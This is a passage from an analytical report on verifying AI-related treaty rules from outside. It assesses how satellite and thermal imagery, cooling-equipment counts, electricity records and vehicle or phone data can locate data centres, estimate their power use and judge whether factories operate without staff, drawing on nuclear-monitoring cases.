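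The 46% figure is a share of computing, not the chance of finding a hidden data centre. A few giant campuses therefore count for more than hundreds of small buildings, and Epoch AI warns that sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing that it misses. The figure also leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024, so part of the missing 54% is computing that nobody tried to find. Most importantly, most of the sites are in the United States, where owners are not hiding them. They announce their projects and apply for permits that local governments often put online. An owner who deliberately left a site out of a declaration would leave few of these leads.

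Getting the first lead is the hard part in a closed country. When the list had 86 sites, only three were Chinese, and Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes this to the limits of open sources, not to where companies are building. Satellite images work as well in Inner Mongolia as in Texas. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one site in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, based on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, and the company's own disclosures.

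A state's intelligence service would have leads that Epoch AI lacks and could pay for far more images. But satellite images would still not help it find a site just above the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, because such a site is too small.

### Checking an owner's account at Ajman and Memphis

Once analysts know where a site is, they can check the owner's claims against what has been built there. The Federation of American Scientists did this for a 100-megawatt data centre that the company Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates.

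Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that work had started. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and a dark strip of disturbed ground, so the announcement was accurate. A sharper image from May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards, five months before anyone publicly said that a data centre would be built there.

On 21 April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows that the builders had not yet laid all the foundations. Work could have progressed in the 18 days between, but later images contradict the claim unless Khazna meant something else by "steel structures", which the report allows is possible. On 22 August the steel was still nearing completion, and the eastern end of the main building was bare foundation. Khazna had first promised that the site would be running by the third quarter of 2025, and later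 moved the end of the initial phase to December 2026.

Images exposed a breach of the rules in Memphis, as well as the optimistic press release at Ajman. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus data centre in Memphis. Photographs taken from an aircraft in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints the company began to remove the extra ones, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent turbines. A satellite image from 19 October shows 12.

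The photographs that revealed the excess turbines came from a flight campaigners arranged over a site that was already well known in Memphis. The report argues that a satellite image would have worked as well. This seems right, because the turbines are easy to count in the October image. But the count showed an excess only because a permit gave a number to compare it with. Both cases therefore support using images to check whether a declaration is correct more strongly than using them to check whether it is complete.

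### Searching without a lead

The Federation of American Scientists doubts that an analyst could pick out even very large data centres without already knowing where to look, because the buildings may be too generic. It calls automatic detection of data centres "primarily conceptual at present". Attempts date back to at least Buskirk (2016), who in *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery* trained classifiers on Landsat images, where a large hall covers a few dozen 30-metre pixels.

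The best measured results are for coal-fired power stations, which are easier to recognise. In 2023, climate researchers trained a model to find them in Sentinel-2 images. In a test on images that were new to the model, half of which showed coal or steel plants, it found 95% of the coal plants. The researchers then ran it over about 180,000 square kilometres of India. This area contained 51 coal plants from the data they had used to build the model. It found 24 of them and flagged 866 other places.

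They then fetched sharper images of all 890 places and ran a second model on them. It kept 55, including 23 of the 24 known plants among the 890. The researchers checked the other 32 themselves and found five cement works with coal power stations that were missing from their database. So about half of the final list was right, and it included sites missing from the official list, which a search for undeclared facilities is meant to find. But the two stages together missed 28 of the 51 known plants.

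The model did so much worse in India than in the test because real landscapes contain very few power stations. The search area contains about 128,000 squares of the size the model examines. It wrongly flagged fewer than one in a hundred, but with so few power stations to find, nearly all its flags were wrong. Some plants also lay across the edge of a square or under cloud. The researchers suggested using images from several dates for each place and retraining the model on its own mistakes. Image models have improved a good deal since 2023, so a search today would probably do better, though the targets would still be rare.

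An automatic search can also go wrong when the landscape changes after the training images were taken. Earth Genome's *Finding 5 billion chickens with human-in-the-loop AI model tuning via Earth Index* describes a model for finding poultry barns that kept flagging solar farms, because both consist of long parallel rows. It also flagged isolated superstores and stretches of motorway. Its labelled examples came from images taken between 2014 and 2016, when there were few solar farms. Data centre designs change faster than barn designs, so a model trained on designs from 2024 might miss those from 2027.

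In newer work, researchers are trying to produce written interpretations of sites as well as flag them. In *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model*, Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) turned 21,837 Sentinel-2 images of construction sites into questions and answers for training a language model. They want the model to compare images from different dates and conclude, for example, that a finished building is probably a data centre. They have published the data and design but no error rates yet.

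### Innocent sites that look suspicious

Trained people make similar mistakes, and theirs can be more harmful because others believe them. Pabian collected several cases from the nuclear field.

Satellite images from 2009 show a large round concrete foundation in a deep pit near the Iranian city of Shiraz. It was the base of a round, 30-storey hotel next to a shopping centre. Photographs that local people had put online showed the hotel, and an older satellite image showed an amusement park on the same spot. Without this evidence, an analyst could easily have reported a reactor, because the foundation resembles the early stages of Iran's reactor at Arak and Iran had told the IAEA that it planned a small research reactor at Shiraz.

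Ordinary sites can look suspicious in satellite images. A building in north-eastern Syria that was suspected of being a secret uranium enrichment plant turned out to be a cotton mill. A German journalist found and interviewed the engineer who had built it, while other volunteers collected photographs and made a three-dimensional model. In 2013 a man who described himself as a former CIA analyst pointed out a "mystery complex" in China on a *Wired* blog, and the story spread until a blogger who knew the area explained that it was a new industrial park. A magazine once published an image of a livestock pen, misidentifying it as India's 1998 nuclear test site.

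In the first three cases, the answer came from observations on the ground or from people with local knowledge. Sharper images of the cotton mill would have shown a cleaner roof edge and more lorries, but not the spindles inside. A verifying body would need somebody who knows what ordinary industry looks like in the country concerned, and would need to look for an innocent explanation before asking other states to act.

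Pabian also recommends that analysts mark each identification as "suspect" when their confidence is low, "possible" when it is medium and "probable" when it is higher. Readers will otherwise take any identification as certain. Under a staffing rule, "possible data centre" would fairly describe a large hall with a substation and a row of generators but no visible cooling.

### Factories with nothing special outside

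How well a search works depends heavily on the type of facility, as nuclear sites show. The German Federal Foreign Office considers even a small reactor for making plutonium large and unusual enough to recognise in satellite images, and notes that analysts have found several during construction. A plant that enriches uranium with centrifuges has a small footprint and few distinctive features, and a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel can look just like other industrial plants. Stores for nuclear warheads are harder still to find, because nobody knows what features to look for and there are too few known examples to train a model.

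Large power stations are among the easiest sites to find in satellite images because of their chimneys, cooling towers and coal heaps. The biggest data centres are the next easiest. There are so few advanced chip plants that analysts can track each one by name.

Robot factories are probably most like the centrifuge plants, since they need no unusual cooling and their power supply is like that of any other workshop. The Federation of American Scientists advises analysts to treat a big hall with only lorries and loading bays around it as a likely warehouse, and a robot factory would fit that description. The Indian test also suggests that robot factories would be hard to recognise. Steel plants, which have less distinctive buildings than coal plants, were harder for the models to identify, and the model that used sharper images identified only just over half of them. For robot factories, satellite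 images are therefore useful mainly after a shipping record or an informant has supplied an address.

### Why construction is easier to see

A building site changes every week, over a large area. The Federation of American Scientists lists the stages for a data centre: clearing, layout, foundations, steel frame, roof, outer walls, cooling and power equipment, and start-up. Before the roof goes on, an image can show the floor layout, and an analyst may be able to use it to estimate how many rows of servers the building will hold. Once the building is finished, the outside barely changes. Analysts can see from cars and lorries that people come and go, but can learn little from them about the work inside.

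Construction also lasts long enough for even satellites that revisit a site infrequently to photograph it. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to start-up. In 18 months Sentinel-2 passes over a site about 110 times, and if cloud spoils two passes out of three, more than 35 usable images remain.

Converted buildings are the main exception. xAI put the first Colossus into a disused appliance factory, so it didn't need to clear a field or build a new hall. The visible changes were the equipment it added outside, such as turbines, cooling units and substations. Smaller data centres may go into existing offices or warehouses with little visible change.

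Building underground hides the finished plant better than it hides the digging. Suppose builders cut a hall of 2,000 square metres and 10 metres high into a mountain. They remove 20,000 cubic metres of rock, which swells to about 30,000 when broken up. Piled 3 metres deep, it covers about 10,000 square metres, or 100 pixels in a free Sentinel-2 image. The site will also have an entrance, a road and a yard for machinery. The images reveal the digging but not its purpose, because a mine or a road tunnel leaves much the same traces.

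The Soviet Union built three plutonium reactors and a processing plant inside a mountain beside the Yenisei river. According to an American intelligence history cited by Pabian, the United States had still identified every Soviet centre for making plutonium and enriched uranium by 1965. Those were vast projects, and smaller ones are harder to find. Iran later put enrichment plants underground at Natanz and Fordow. Centrifuges suit underground sites because they use little electricity and need no cooling equipment outside. A large data centre would be much less suited to them, since it needs a heavy power supply and turns nearly all of that power into heat that has to be removed.

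## Measuring a site's heat and electricity use

A large hall with cooling units beside it may be a busy data centre or an empty one whose chips have not yet been installed. Inspectors can distinguish the two by measuring heat and electricity use. The heat given off almost equals the electricity used, because the chips store no energy and the data leaving the building carry almost none. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts (MW) continuously uses 100 MW × 8,760 hours, or 876 gigawatt-hours (GWh), in a year and must constantly remove about 100 MW of heat. An outsider can therefore estimate its power use from the electricity going in or the heat coming out.

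Few sites run at full capacity all year. Epoch AI puts the average consumption of the large AI data centres it tracks at 60% to 80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. At that rate, a 100 MW site would use about 530 to 700 GWh a year. An analyst can estimate how much power a site could use by counting its cooling units, but needs a meter reading or some measurement of its heat to find out how much it actually uses.

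### How a thermal image works

Warm surfaces give off more infrared radiation than cool ones. A thermal sensor on a satellite measures this radiation, and software converts it into a temperature, using an assumed value for how well the surface radiates. The sensor needs no sunlight, so it can work at night, but clouds block its view.

Each pixel records an average over the ground it covers, which dilutes small hot objects. To a good approximation,

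rise in the pixel's temperature = share of the pixel that is warm × how much warmer that part is

A patch 20 degrees Celsius warmer than its surroundings raises a pixel's temperature reading by about 5 degrees if it fills a quarter of the pixel, but by only 0.2 degrees if it fills a hundredth.

The thermal pixels of the American Landsat satellites, whose images are free, are about 100 metres wide and cover 10,000 square metres. A roof of 2,500 square metres, slightly larger than the building that 10,000 H100-equivalents need, would fill a quarter of a pixel, and a group of cooling units covering 100 square metres would fill a hundredth. Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*, puts the temperature resolution of two earlier Landsat satellites at about 0.5 to 1 degree. At that resolution, the warm roof would show up but the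 cooling units would not. This makes data centres harder to find, because the cooling system carries heat out of the hall and the units outside are often the warmest part of the site.

The British company SatVu sells thermal images with pixels 3.5 metres wide. The same cooling units would fill about eight pixels, most of which would show nearly the full 20 degrees. SatVu's current satellite, HotSat-2, went into orbit on 30 March 2026, according to WMO's *HOTSAT-2*. Each image covers 16 square kilometres, according to SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), so covering a country the size of China once would take about 600,000 images. The company plans a fleet of ten satellites that could photograph a place up to 20 times a day, according to Payload's *SatVu positions thermal imaging as the missing EO layer*. Even with that fleet, sharp thermal images, like sharp optical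 ones, would be better for checking known sites than for searching a country.

In December 2025 SatVu published a thermal image of a large bitcoin-mining data centre in Rockdale, Texas. Differences in temperature among the chillers and transformers show which parts of the site were running. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) reports that HotSat-2 recorded activity at a Cuban refinery in April 2026, two days before the government announced the first products refined there from domestic crude oil. SatVu chose these examples to advertise its service, so they don't show how often the method fails. Even with sharper sensors, analysts couldn't use heat to tell a hall full of bitcoin machines from one full of AI chips, because both give off the same kind of heat, and they couldn't use it to tell whether anyone works at the site.

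Aircraft and drones can get closer. Ordinary photographs of the 35 gas turbines at xAI's first Memphis data centre could not show how many were in use. DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025) reports that thermal images from a flight in April 2025 showed 33 of them giving off heat. Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* reports that in January 2026 reporters used a thermal drone to film turbines running without a permit at the company's power plant in Southaven, Mississippi. Campaigners and reporters could fly there because American airspace is fairly open. An international body would normally need the suspect state's permission to fly over a site.

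### What thermal images revealed at nuclear sites

The most careful tests come from plants that enrich uranium or make plutonium. Bernstein studied the Portsmouth plant in Ohio, which enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, a method that uses about ten times as much electricity as centrifuges for the same output. Each of its three main buildings had a roof of 11 to 13 hectares, which covered eight to nine pixels in Landsat images of the time. Only 50 of about 200 archived images were usable, mostly because the others were cloudy or had missing previews or data. Bernstein analysed one from February 1991 and one from March 1994.

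The machinery should have warmed the roofs by at least 5 or 6 degrees in summer and by 10 to 15 degrees or more for most of the year. All three buildings stood out in both images, even though a steady wind of 24 kilometres an hour could cool the roofs by about 15 degrees and the sun could warm them by nearly as much. Between the two dates the operator had shut down most of the equipment in one building. Its roof looked cooler than its neighbours' in 1994, but the data were too poor for Bernstein to be sure the shutdown was the reason. A centrifuge plant of the same capacity would have covered about one pixel. Bernstein concluded that thermal images alone were too weak to verify an agreement, but that they could justify an inspection or reduce the number of inspections a known plant needed.

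*Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares 29 Landsat images of North Korea's main nuclear centre, taken between January 2022 and March 2024, with other reports of what was running there. The reactors never showed strong heat while they were shut down, but they sometimes showed little heat while they were running. Strong heat was therefore good evidence that a reactor was on, but a cool image did little to show that it was off.

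The results for the centrifuge plant at Yongbyon are worse. A UN panel judged that it ran continuously from at least February 2022 to February 2024. In the month-by-month lists that CSIS published, the plant shows a strong heat pattern in 11 of those 25 months and a weak one or none in 13. The pattern is weak or absent in every December, January and February. Heat from inside a building ought to stand out most in cold weather, as Bernstein calculated for Portsmouth. The seasonal differences therefore suggest that much of the warmth came from sunlight on the plant's dark roofs, a problem that CSIS also warns about. If so, even some of the strong months are poor evidence that the plant was running.

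Water discharged from a site can reveal more about its heat output than its roof does. CSIS's *Thermal Imagery Analysis of Continued Activity at Yongbyon* reports that Landsat images from January and February 2022 showed warm water leaving one of the Yongbyon reactors and a semicircle of open water in an otherwise frozen river. Large cooling towers also give off plumes of vapour that can be visible in ordinary photographs. In *Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors*, Zhang and von Hippel (2000) used declassified American Corona spy satellite pictures to argue that commercial satellites with a resolution of 1 metre could detect such plumes. A data centre with evaporative cooling might be detectable in the same way on a cold day, although a plume shows only that the towers are working, and an office block can have cooling towers too.

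SatVu's first satellite, launched in 2023, gave analysts much sharper thermal images of nuclear sites. Imagery analysts and students at Stanford University compared these with ordinary satellite photographs and other public evidence, looking for signs of weapons work that photographs alone would miss. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) reports their conclusion that a previously dormant North Korean reactor was probably running. SatVu's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center, North Korea* describes images from the last three months of 2023 that showed heat at two Yongbyon reactors and warmer water coming from a pumping station. Before these images, observers had relied on clues such as melting snow.

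The Stanford group also wanted to automate the work, since satellites photograph millions of square kilometres a day and one analyst can examine only about 100. In 2024 no software could determine from images whether a site was making weapons, because the signs are faint and differ from one plant to the next. The experiment supports using sharp thermal images to learn whether a known reactor is on, but it is much weaker evidence that they could reveal an unknown plant.

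### Warm ground is a poor measure of power

Warming around a new data centre is not necessarily a measure of its electricity use. Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*, used satellite data at 500-metre resolution to compare land temperatures before and after thousands of data centres opened. They found that the ground warmed by about 2 degrees on average at the sites and by 1 degree as far as 4.5 kilometres away, which they attributed to the data centres' waste heat.

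Judge (2026) disagrees in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, an analysis for the data-centre consultancy Uptime Institute. Judge argues that concrete roofs and car parks, which absorb sunlight, are enough to explain the measured warming. Most of the sites were fairly small, at around 10 to 20 MW, and the warming was abrupt, whereas data centres power up gradually.

The arithmetic supports Judge on waste heat. Spread over a circle with a radius of 4.5 kilometres, 20 MW comes to about 0.3 watts per square metre, while the midday sun delivers several hundred. But the roofs and car parks of one data centre can't warm the ground 4.5 kilometres away either, so other construction nearby may partly explain the warming. An analyst who took the 2 degrees as a sign of heavy power use could wrongly conclude that a new warehouse uses a lot of power. Comparing a site with similar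 buildings nearby, preferably at night, would remove some of the error.

### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Even a perfect thermal image gives temperatures, not megawatts. Most of a data centre's heat leaves in moving air or evaporating water, and the amount depends on the flow as well as the temperature. Epoch AI therefore estimates power from the size of the cooling equipment in optical images. Its researchers collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how capacity depends on the type of unit, the number and width of its fans, and the floor area it takes up. They then use two formulas:

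IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

*IT power* is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. *Peak PUE* (power usage effectiveness) is the site's total power capacity divided by its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless it has better information. At a hypothetical site, ten cooling units that each remove 11 MW have a combined capacity of 110 MW. Dividing by an overhead of 1.1 implies 100 MW of IT power, and multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.2 gives 120 MW for the whole site.

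One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit gives a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. The industry usually counts every 3 gallons a minute as 4,396 watts of cooling, so the permitted flow corresponds to 211.7 MW, less than 1% above the model's estimate.

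This close match confirms only the capacity of the towers. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 237 MW of IT power for the site's three buildings, or 79 MW each. Reading the 210.5 MW as the building's computing load would therefore overestimate that load by a factor of more than two and a half. The gap is much too large to be ordinary cooling overhead, so the building presumably has spare towers or runs them well below their rated flow. It is safer for a verifying body to treat cooling capacity as a rough upper limit on computing load than as a measurement of it.

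Where Epoch AI could compare the model's predictions with another figure, such as one based on a known number of chips, the predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted the model using the same figures. They also estimate an 80% chance that their figure for IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so an estimate of 100 MW would mean 71 to 140 MW. Based on manufacturers' specifications, the error could be even larger, up to a factor of two either way, depending on how the owner runs the equipment.

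The largest published mistake came from misidentifying the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, the researchers applied their formula for cooling towers to air-cooled condensers, which, unlike cooling towers, do not cool by evaporating water. They noticed the mistake because the result, 1.5 gigawatts, was unrealistic for a building of that size. If the same error had turned 40 MW into 100 MW, the result would have looked reasonable.

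Rough estimates can still expose a large exaggeration. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that a count of the site's cooling equipment in January 2026 implied about 350 MW, despite claims that it had reached 1 gigawatt. Even if the true figure were twice the estimate, the site would fall short of 1 gigawatt. Under a staffing rule, an owner would be more likely to understate a data centre's size than exaggerate it. A cooling count could catch that too, if the difference is large and the cooling equipment is outside.

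### Electricity records, substations and turbines

The most direct way to measure a site's electricity use is to read its meter, which belongs to the utility or the owner. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, while use in most commercial buildings falls after closing time. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest searching utility records for large, steady loads. But a 10 MW data centre's load looks much like that of a chip plant, smelter, paper mill or chemical works. Bitcoin mines are especially hard to distinguish from data centres, and the US government has identified 137 mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW.

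Getting the utility's cooperation is the greater difficulty, because the records are in the country under suspicion, where the state may own the grid. Scher and colleagues expect governments to share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive. They would have inspectors visit any site with unusually high consumption. This should work well when a company is hiding a data centre from its own government, but a government that is hiding the site itself can leave the customer out of the records it shares.

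National electricity totals are too coarse to reveal a hidden data centre. An outside body might compare the electricity a country generates with the amount its customers use, much as it would with chips, but a small error in the figure for power-line losses would conceal the site. If a country generates 1,000 terawatt-hours a year and loses 5% of it in its power lines, a 100 MW data centre uses less than 0.9 terawatt-hours, under 2% of those losses. Records for a single district or power line would be far more revealing, if the body could get them.

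Satellites can photograph power lines and substations without the utility's cooperation. At the first Colossus site in Memphis, the local utility had published the capacity of two substations, 8 MW for an old one and 150 MW for a new one. The Federation of American Scientists found a third in satellite images, about as big as the new one, and inferred that it supplied another 150 MW. The utility's announcements give the same figure for the extra supply. Cooling estimates for the site ranged more widely, from 200 to 500 MW, around an expected total of 300 MW. The substation method worked better here because analysts could compare the third substation with a local one of known capacity. In a country that publishes no such figures, an analyst would have to guess how many megawatts a substation of that size can carry, and it might also serve other customers.

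A site with its own generators may take little power from the grid, but gas turbines are easy to count, and their rated output limits the power they can supply. By June 2026 the turbines at Colossus 2 could support about 900 MW of IT power, and the cooling equipment about 850 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer*. A company filing implied at least about 830 MW of server power. Each estimate could be wrong, but the turbine and cooling figures depend on different equipment and assumptions, so their agreement is stronger evidence than a second count of the cooling fans would be.

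On-site generators also make utility records less useful. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which is less than some naval reactors can produce. They also note that computing power per watt has been growing about 1.6-fold a year. If that continues for three years, the same amount of computing will need about a quarter of the electricity, or 32 MW. A rule requiring utilities to report every customer above a fixed number of megawatts would therefore miss more computing each year unless the parties kept lowering the threshold.

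Night lights are a weak guide to a data centre's electricity use. American weather satellites record them worldwide every night, in pixels about 750 metres wide. Brightness follows electricity use fairly well over a city or a province, but a data centre uses nearly all its power on computing and cooling, and very little on outdoor lamps. A new bright spot in dark countryside could still lead an analyst to a construction site and help date the work.

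### Which facilities stand out

A facility is easier to detect by its heat if that heat is concentrated in a small area. A data centre that draws 10 MW in a building of 2,000 square metres produces 5,000 watts of heat per square metre of floor. In a hypothetical assembly plant of 100,000 square metres, 2,000 robots drawing an average of 2 kW each would use 4 MW, or only 40 watts per square metre. The midday sun delivers many times that to the roof. A "lights-out" plant, which runs without people, can also do without most lighting and heating. Paint ovens or metal presses would raise the total, but a factory that only assembles parts may be impossible to identify by its heat or electricity use.

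Power stations are at the other extreme. A nuclear station typically turns about a third of its heat into electricity and has to release the rest, so a station generating 1,000 MW of electricity gives off about 2,000 MW of heat, mostly through cooling towers or warm water. Gas and coal stations also release a lot of heat. Solar and wind farms don't, but they can be found without a thermal sensor.

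Most of the sites that are confused with large data centres are heavy industry. Scher and colleagues note that aluminium smelters and desalination plants have power lines of comparable size. A thermal image may not distinguish a data centre from a smelter, because both are hot. Heat and building size together are more distinctive. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US survey in which 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, against 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a building of 2,000 square metres is unusual. A data centre of about 1 MW can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, so this clue no longer helps to identify it.

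Sensors on the ground at a suspected underground site can pick up vibration from fans and compressors, but only at close range, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search. Baker and colleagues similarly propose using infrared images mainly in combination with inspections of suspect sites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* concludes that a data centre on the seabed would be hard to detect in operation but easier during construction and maintenance.

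## Judging from outside whether a site works without people

Measurements of heat and electricity can show that a plant is running, but not whether anyone is inside. An observer has to infer that people are absent, which is harder than confirming from a clear image that a building exists. Even a hundred images of an empty car park don't prove that the building is empty, because staff may come by bus, park underground or arrive after the satellite has passed.

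The value of an image with no sign of staff depends on how likely an image of a staffed site is to show one. Let *d* be that probability. If the images are independent, the chance that *n* images of a staffed site all show no sign of staff is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. For six images, that chance is less than 2% when *d* is 50%, but about 74% when *d* is 5%, so at the lower value six such images are very weak evidence that a site is unstaffed.

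Satellite images are seldom independent, because most passes have come at about 10:30 or 13:30 local time, as Smartt, Lee and colleagues (2019) point out in *Detection via Persistence*. More images taken at those times would still miss the night shift, which an owner would probably automate first.

### Signs that people come to work

Parked cars are the easiest sign to count, but only in sharp images. A car covers about 8 square metres, less than one pixel in the daily 3-metre images that *Vehicle Vectors and Traffic Patterns from Planet Imagery* (2024) describes. In an image with half-metre pixels, it covers about 32 pixels, but somebody has to order that image.

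A change in the number of cars can reveal that a factory has reopened. In 2020 a team counted about 18 cars in the staff car park of Tesla's Shanghai factory on 31 January and more than 100 on 10 February, according to Sixth Tone. This matched press reports that the plant was running again after the holiday and the first weeks of the epidemic. But a hundred cars could not have carried a large car factory's whole workforce, so most of the workers must have come some other way. A nearly empty car park also doesn't prove that a plant is shut, because a highly automated plant at full output might have as few cars outside as this one had when it was closed.

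Buses can carry far more of a workforce than cars do, but an analyst needs images taken as they arrive. In May 2018 Sandia National Laboratories and the satellite company BlackSky tried this at an industrial plant under construction, and obtained six images within 25 hours. In *Detection via Persistence*, Haddal, Ohlinger and colleagues describe vehicles dropping workers off and picking them up during the day. They suggest that tracking the buses would help an analyst estimate the number of construction workers, but they did not test this against a real headcount. The whole trial produced fewer than 50 images, and these contained thousands of changes, too many for people to label by hand.

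A car park that fills and empties at the same hours every day is better evidence of a workforce than a single count at noon, since visitors and delivery drivers don't keep to shifts. Canteens and dormitories are less informative. Analysts in the Sandia trial could not tell whether some small buildings were canteens, clinics, offices or stores. Occupied housing proves that people live near a site, but not which building they work in or what they do there. The Korea Times (2022) quoted analysts who saw occupied staff housing at Yongbyon in North Korea as one sign that the complex was ready to expand.

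Lighting is weak evidence of whether people work at a site, because security lights stay on at empty sites and people can work in windowless buildings. Brightness at night tracks the size of a factory's business fairly well across factories, but it tracks changes at a single factory much less closely.

Phone location data comes closest to counting people. MIT News' *Measuring the economy with location data* describes how the company Thasos drew boundaries around workplaces and used location data from phone apps to estimate, among other things, how many hours people worked in a factory. In 2018 its data showed that overnight activity at Tesla's factory had risen by 30% between June and October, No Jitter reported, and investors used this before Tesla published its production figures. The method needs many phones running suitable apps. It would fail at a site where workers must leave their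 phones at the gate, and a foreign organization might have no lawful way to get the data.

### How accurate the counts have been

The best test of vehicle counts is *Satellite Data for Economic Insights* (Kraft, Martinis and colleagues, 2025), which used free radar images to estimate how full the storage areas for new vehicles were at 18 German plants between 2014 and 2024. The pixels were far too coarse to show single cars, but a fuller storage area returned a stronger echo. The study deliberately left out employee car parks, so it did not measure staffing.

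Their estimates had a correlation of 0.74 with Germany's monthly car production, so they accounted for about 55% of its variation (0.74 squared). For individual car makers, the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.69. The researchers could check only one plant by itself, Volkswagen's in Hanover, where the correlation was nearly 0.6, which accounts for about a third of the variation. The method missed the pandemic shutdowns at Ford's plant in Cologne and Audi's in Ingolstadt, perhaps because the lorries stopped too and finished cars stayed where they were. An analyst who used the same images to judge whether one plant was running in a particular week would often be wrong.

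Counts of people's own cars have gone wrong for simpler reasons. In 2020 researchers at Harvard argued that fuller hospital car parks in Wuhan pointed to an outbreak of COVID-19 as early as August 2019. According to DW's *COVID-19 may have been spreading since August*, they had 111 images of six hospitals over 28 months, or roughly one image of each hospital every six weeks. BBC's *Coronavirus* (2020) found that tall buildings hid large parts of the car parks in some images. In one pair, the 2019 image was taken from a different angle and showed spaces that were hidden in the 2018 image. Part of the apparent rise could therefore have come from the change in angle. One hospital also had an underground car park, and the researchers had not compared Wuhan with other cities.

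Another claim about Wuhan was closer to what a staffing rule would require, because it relied on an absence of phone signals. A unit of the American defence contractor Sierra Nevada argued that a "hazardous event" had struck the city's virology institute in October 2019, since phones there had produced no signals for 18 days. The Daily Beast's *Busted* reported that the analysts had data from at most seven phones, and in most months from two or fewer. The same data contained no phones in March and April 2019, when nobody suspected an accident. The gap began during a national holiday, though that explains only its first days. Satellite images from 17 October, in the middle of the gap, showed cars in the laboratory's car park and ordinary traffic on the road, so people were going to work and the analysts had too few phones to detect them.

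### Vehicles and melted snow at Yongbyon

For years, analysts have judged from outside whether North Korean plants are running. Conditions were unusually good at Yongbyon in early 2022, when a satellite photographed the site after an overnight snowfall, before sun or wind had cleared much snow from the roofs. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Center* (2022) reported that snow still covered the halls that hold the uranium centrifuges but had melted on the buildings that probably contain the control room and the equipment for feeding uranium gas in and taking it out. It concluded that enrichment was probably continuing, since centrifuge halls are kept at a steady temperature and may not give off enough heat to melt snow.

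In January 2025, snow had melted on one centrifuge hall at Yongbyon but not on the other. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) suggested that the snow-covered hall was either idle or better insulated. The analysts had argued three years earlier that a working hall can stay covered in snow. If so, the snow is poor evidence that this hall was idle.

Melted snow is an even weaker sign of staff, because a plant without people would melt it just as well. Many North Korean workplaces have little or no heating, so 38 North's analysts attribute a snow-free roof among snow-covered ones mostly to equipment or to materials that have to stay warm.

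Vehicle numbers can even rise when output falls. 38 North's *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Center* (2021) reported that vehicles kept appearing around Yongbyon's 5-megawatt reactor in early 2021, while it showed no sign of running. Two years later, 38 North's *Possible Refueling at Yongbyon's 5 MWe Reactor* (2023) reported more vehicles than usual and described them as a possible sign of maintenance. North Korea has usually shut the reactor down for maintenance. A highly automated factory may likewise have the most cars outside when its machines have stopped for repair.

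Even together, vehicles and melting snow reveal little about whether a site works without people. In spring 2026 analysts saw both at a new building in Yongbyon that may be for enriching uranium. Radio Free Asia's *Satellite imagery reveals increased activity at North Korean nuclear complex* (2026) could report only, based on the snow, that the building probably had electricity and that people were at least still fitting out the inside.

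### Factories that are said to have no workers

The best-known "dark factory" is Xiaomi's phone plant in the Changping district of Beijing, which opened in 2024. It covers 81,000 square metres, has 11 production lines and can make about 10 million phones a year. *No lights, no workers* (Lam, 2025) describes it as running around the clock "without any human presence". *Xiaomi's self-optimizing autonomous factory will make 10M+ phones a year* (New Atlas) claims only that no humans work on the production lines.

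Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, claimed less than either. In a video that Lam quotes, he said that "100% of the key processes are automated", so people may still work in processes that Xiaomi does not consider key. Xinhua's *China's Xiaomi opens new factory in Beijing* (2024) reported that robots do "the majority of the work". The consultancy Roland Berger calls the plant "nearly fully automated" in *Building autonomous factories to solve the labor scarcity challenge* (2026). None of these accounts gives a headcount, but the more careful ones all suggest that some people remain. At Xiaomi's newer appliance factory in Wuhan, which makes an air conditioner every 6.5 seconds, All About Industries mentions "very few workers and engineers".

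Chang'an's car factory in Chongqing has a similar reputation, but Grant-Chapman and colleagues write only that it can "theoretically" run in the dark without human labour.

*The last one turns off the lights* (2025), an article from the organisers of the German industrial fair Hannover Messe, describes most such plants as "lights-sparse" in practice. People still come in for maintenance, machine setup and audits, and when something unexpected happens. Philips makes electric shavers at Drachten in the Netherlands with more than 120 robots and a small team that does the final quality checks. The longest unattended runs are at the Japanese company FANUC, where robots build other robots for up to 30 days at a time. Lam cites a report that FANUC was already doing this in 2003, at about 50 robots a day.

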